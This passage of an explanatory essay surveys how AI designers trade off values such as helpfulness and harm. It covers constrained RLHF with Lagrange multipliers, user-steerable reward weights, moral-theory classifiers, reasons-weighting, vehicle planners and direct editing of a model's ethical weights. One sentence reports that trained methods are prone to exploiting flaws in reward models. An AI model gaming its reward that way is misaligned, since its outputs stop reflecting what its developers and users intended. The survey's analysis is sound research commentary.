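Designers can also set a limit on one value and maximise another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes this for chatbots. A reward model scores each answer for helpfulness, a separate cost model scores it for harm, and the aim is the highest average reward with an average cost no greater than a limit, d. Training turns the limit into a penalty:

score = reward − λ × (cost − d)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and training keeps adjusting it. In a simple version, each round ends with this step:

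new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d), but never below zero

Suppose the limit is 2, the step size is 0.1 and λ is 0.3. If the average cost is 5, λ rises to 0.6, which increases the penalty for harmful answers in the next round. If the average cost then drops to 1, λ falls to 0.5. λ settles when the average cost equals the limit, or at zero if the answers stay below the limit without any penalty.

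There is still a weight on harm, λ, which Chittepu and colleagues describe as a "shadow price". A λ of 0.6 means that an extra unit of harm is worth accepting only if it brings at least 0.6 units of helpfulness. Nobody chooses this value directly; it follows from the limit on harm, the model and the questions people ask. If a new model tends to give more harmful answers, λ rises and the limit stays the same, whereas with a fixed weight the harm would rise. The designers' moral decision is therefore where to set the limit, rather than how much weight to give harm. That decision is hard to discuss in public, because a harm score of 2 on a neural network's scale means much less to most people than a speed limit.

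Chittepu and colleagues use the same idea without retraining the language model. The model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. Suppose a full answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 6, a careful partial answer has 5 and 1, and a refusal has 1 and 0. The system returns the full answer if λ is 0.5, the partial answer if λ is 0.7, and the refusal if λ is 5. The researchers tried different values of λ on a small set of prompts and found that 0.6 was right for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Retraining by the 2023 method still produced the best balance of all the methods they compared.

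A limit on the average harm score allows rare disasters. A hundred answers that each score 1 have the same average as 99 harmless answers that score 0 and one that scores 100. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of scores. The trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, so the choice of reference model matters. A model may also seem to meet the limit only because of lucky test results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a method proven to keep the chance of returning an unsafe model below a threshold the user sets.

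Limits also have a less obvious drawback. If the most helpful answers already fall within the limit, λ is zero and the remaining harm carries no penalty. A chatbot could then give a slightly more helpful answer that does noticeably more harm, as long as average harm stayed within the limit.

### One model, many balances

Developers can instead leave the weight given to each value open until someone uses the model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes three ways to do this. Developers can train a separate model for every set of weights, which is expensive. They can train one specialist model for each value and blend the specialists afterwards. Or they can train a single model that takes the weights as an input.

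Karouzos and Aletras (2026) took the last approach in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original language model unchanged and adds two adapters, small sets of extra network parameters. In training, the system picks a balance, such as 70 per cent helpfulness and 30 per cent harmlessness, and mixes the adapters in that proportion. The mixed model writes a group of answers, and two scoring models rate them. The system rescales each set of ratings so that neither dominates just because its numbers are more spread out, then combines them with the same 70/30 weights. It adjusts both adapters to make the better answers more likely, and repeats the process with other balances. After training, anyone running the model can choose a balance by changing the mix.

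On a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, moving LambdaMix's weights from one extreme to the other changed average harmlessness by 1.98 points, compared with 0.38 for the best rival method that takes the weights as an input. At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both values than models trained for exactly that balance. It needed 32,000 training answers, compared with 160,000 for five separate models. On one of the four base models, however, another method offered a better range of trade-offs.

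Karouzos and Aletras give sample answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing:

| Weight on helpfulness | What the model did | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declined and offered ethical strategies | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explained scarcity tactics and warned against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explained how a high "original price" makes a discount look better, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

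The middle answer has the lowest harmlessness rating, even though harmlessness had half the weight for that answer and none for the one in the last row. Across 11 settings, however, raising the weight on harmlessness never lowered the average harmlessness score. A setting is therefore a better guide to the model's overall behavior than to any particular answer.

*MATO* (2026) compares how different methods respond to changes in the relative weights of helpfulness and humour. Methods that involve training respond smoothly but are more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward models. Methods that only put the weights in the prompt respond less smoothly.

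*One Model for All* (2026) points out that ordinary training commits every user to one average preference chosen by the developer. Letting users choose makes sense for humour or length, but less sense for harm, because the person harmed may be someone else. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users could turn harmlessness down, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. A developer who only allows harmlessness weights between 0.5 and 1 has still made a fixed moral decision, though a looser one. The default also matters because, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), users "seldom articulate explicit weights".

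Writing rules instead of setting weights leaves the same problem. *Ethical Guardrails for AI* proposes that users build their own ethical policies and that the software settle conflicts between rules by weighted averaging, an order of precedence or triggers in the context. Someone still has to set the weights, the order or the triggers.

### A distribution over moral theories

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz and colleagues replace the verdict with a description of which moral theories a case involves. Each case gets three shares that add up to 1, for example 0.5 for consequentialism, 0.2 for virtue ethics and 0.3 for deontology. They divide each theory into five sub-theories, such as act utilitarianism, the ethics of care and Kantian ethics.

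They collected 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory, mostly from stories people told on internet forums. Where they couldn't find enough, they used the language model DeepSeek to fill the gaps. They also used DeepSeek to estimate the three shares for each case, because its estimates were the closest to those of human annotators.

Their classifier receives the shares, details such as the severity of the consequences and the person's intention, and 1,920 numbers representing the text. Three learning methods predict which sub-theory the case belongs to, and a fourth combines their predictions. The combined prediction matched the label in 88.89 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 85.56 per cent without the shares and 77.78 per cent with the text alone. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 cases, and if that was its size, including the shares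 added only three correct predictions.

The classifier named the right sub-theory 88.89 per cent of the time, but this figure does not measure how often it reached the right moral verdict. The figure may also overstate how well the classifier recognises theories. DeepSeek helped to produce some of the cases and then supplied information that the classifier used to sort them, so the classifier may partly have learned DeepSeek's idea of a Kantian dilemma.

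A share of 0.5 for consequentialism means that the case fits consequentialist reasoning to that degree. It isn't a credence, which would be a degree of belief that consequentialism is true.

Aijaz and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to people. This is a sensible use of a distribution, but the number of cases sent depends on a technical setting. The classifier's predictions were very spread out, so the researchers sharpened them with a standard formula that shifts probability towards the most likely theories. At their setting of 0.6, a prediction of 50, 30 and 20 per cent becomes about 61, 26 and 13 per cent, without any new evidence. If the system sent people every case in which no theory reached 60 per cent, it would send this one before the sharpening but not after it.

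If the theories disagree about what to do, the method can't resolve the conflict. A user or designer can pick one theory and follow it. The method avoids a fixed trade-off by not making that decision itself.

### Reasons that cancel other reasons

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) weigh reasons instead of values. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. Other facts can cancel a reason (undercutters), weaken it (attenuators) or strengthen it (amplifiers).

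In their example, lightly adapted here, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, but his hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier that day, wants it. It then emerges that the mother has released him from the promise and that the niece sincerely regrets the theft.

| Reason | Counts | Weight at first | Weight after release and regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 | 0 |
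| He would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 | 2 |
| His niece is hungry | For giving it to her | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | For giving it to her | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Against giving it to her | 3 | 1 |

At first, eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so he should eat it. Afterwards, eating it scores 2 and giving it away scores 4.

The release would be hard to represent in a weighted sum of values such as fidelity and kindness, because his mother's words remove the reason the promise gave him rather than outweigh it. A designer who used fixed weights would have to build this into the rating for fidelity, where it would be harder to see. However, this design still adds up reasons at the end, so it only changes what goes into the sum. A reason's weight also can't fall below zero, so a fact that switches from counting for an act to counting against it, like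 the torturer's pleasure in Dancy's example, would need a separate entry as a reason against.

Experts have to draw the map of reasons and decide the right answer in a set of sample cases. The program then looks for default weights that reproduce those answers. It starts with ten sets of weights, keeps the ones that get the most cases right, mixes them, makes random changes and repeats the process 100 times. Alcaraz and colleagues tested the program on artificial cases with five options each. With 50 considerations, it was right in at least 90 per cent of new cases. When they gave every consideration the same weight, it was still right in 62 to 73 per cent. Much of the success therefore came from the map.

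Alcaraz and colleagues found that accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when they gave each training case a 40 per cent chance of having its answer replaced at random. This suggests that the program can tolerate experts' careless mistakes, but it would still learn a prejudice that all the experts share, because that kind of error isn't random. They say their framework isn't ready for real use.

### Weights that change on the road

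Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, return to the car stuck behind a cyclist. As in their other study, the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist each get a score from 0 to 1, but here the system checks each score against a threshold of 0.7 instead of adding the scores together. If any score falls below the threshold, the car plans a new path, and it can temporarily reduce the penalty for crossing into the other lane.

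Without this supervision, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

The threshold serves as an alarm rather than a guarantee. The cyclist's score starts to fall when the car is less than 8 metres away. If the car passes at 1.5 metres, the formula gives about 0.27 for safety, far below the threshold, so almost any overtaking on a narrow road would set off the alarm again. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger doesn't resolve conflicts between values. In this test, the system relaxed the lane rule because the designers had made that the penalty it could relax. The designers also set the thresholds, which neither the driver nor the cyclist can change during the trip.

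*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that gives passengers more influence. When a passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy", a language model sets a target speed and new weights from 1 to 10 for speed, smoothness, staying in the lane and avoiding collisions. The passenger then reads a summary in everyday language and can accept it or ask for changes. The passenger's requests cannot change one penalty, which is very large and applies to any path with a collision probability above a set threshold.

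The summary leaves out the trade-off. For the dizzy passenger, speed and collision risk both had a weight of 5. When a passenger said "We are very late, please be quick", the weight on collision risk stayed at 5, but the weight on speed rose to 9 and the target speed doubled to 20 metres per second. Collision risk so counted for 44 per cent less relative to speed. According to the summary, the car would still be cautious about safety, which is true only in a weak sense. Other road users bear part of this risk, but nobody asks for their confirmation.

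The language model can also set weights from a description of the scene. In a simulated merge onto a main road, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used a description that wrongly said the car had already joined the lane, and that there was no immediate risk of collision. The car crashed, despite the penalty that nobody can lower. It merged safely when they used a cautious description before the merge and the first description, which favoured speed, only afterwards. So whoever or whatever describes the scene has as much control over the trade-off as the passenger.

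### Editing the weight of a promise

If the weights are readable, someone can also change them directly after training. In November 2026, Kai Yi Ji tested this in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* with a small model trained on synthetic text. The model chooses between two workshops, and each workshop's score is the number of people it would help plus a weight for any commitment to run it:

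score = beneficiaries + commitment weight

Training produced a weight of about 12 for an ordinary promise and about 24 for a formal pledge. Ji changed these to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scores 5.5, so it ranks above an unpromised workshop for five but below one for six. A pledged workshop for three scores 7.5, which ranks above an unpromised workshop for six but below one for eight.

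| Type of conflict | Intended choice | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, 1–2 more people in the other group | Keep the promise | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Promise, 3–6 more people | Help the larger group | 8.3% | 100% |
| Pledge, 1–4 more people | Keep the pledge | 100% | 100% |
| Pledge, 5–6 more people | Help the larger group | 0% | 83.3% |

The model's accuracy on factual questions, such as which workshop would help more people, didn't change. The remaining failures with pledges occurred because some versions of the model confused a room number with the number of people. As a side effect, the edit caused ties, because the new weights differ by exactly 2. When a pledge competed with a promise to help two more people, the two options scored the same and the model picked whichever came first.

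A cruder edit, which made the model choose whichever workshop helped more people, did equally well on the large conflicts. But it also made the model break every ordinary promise in the small conflicts, which shows why Ji checked those too.

This is good evidence that an editor can precisely change one moral priority when the model keeps it in a labelled place, but not that anyone could do the same to a chatbot. Ji designed the scoring rule, and the two kinds of commitment are fictional categories. In three attempts to train models without this built-in structure, none learned the intended priorities well enough to run the editing test. Being able to read the weights also doesn't settle who should edit them. Anyone with access could remove the weight given to promises as easily as Ji reduced it.

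### Where the decision goes

The trade-off doesn't disappear under any of these methods, but the person who makes it can change, and so can the time when they make it:

| Method | What is fixed | Who can revise it | Where the final choice is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed score | The weights | Designers | In the weighted sum |
| Separate scores | The list of values and how to measure them | Designers | By the person who sees the scores |
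| Limit on harm | The limit | Developers | In a sum with a calculated penalty |
| Several rewards | The scoring models and the permitted settings | Developers; users choose the balance | In the model, at the chosen balance |
| Distribution over theories | The list of theories and the labelled cases | Researchers | Outside the system, by a person or an added rule |
| Weighing reasons | The map of reasons and the default weights | Experts, by changing the map or the sample cases | In a sum of adjusted weights |
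| Reasons-based supervision | The thresholds and which penalties can be relaxed | Engineers | In the car's path planner |
| Language-driven tuning | The types of cost and the large collision penalty | Engineers; passengers and scene descriptions change the weights | In the car's path planner |
| Editing exposed weights | The scoring formula | Anyone with access to the model | In the edited sum |

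Designers can combine these methods. A chatbot developer could limit average harm, let users choose a balance within that limit and send doubtful cases to staff. This would give more people a say but make it harder to establish who was responsible for a bad answer. The developer could blame the user's setting, the user could blame the developer's limit, and the staff might never have seen the case. A record of the limit, the setting and the separate scores behind each answer would help settle such disputes.
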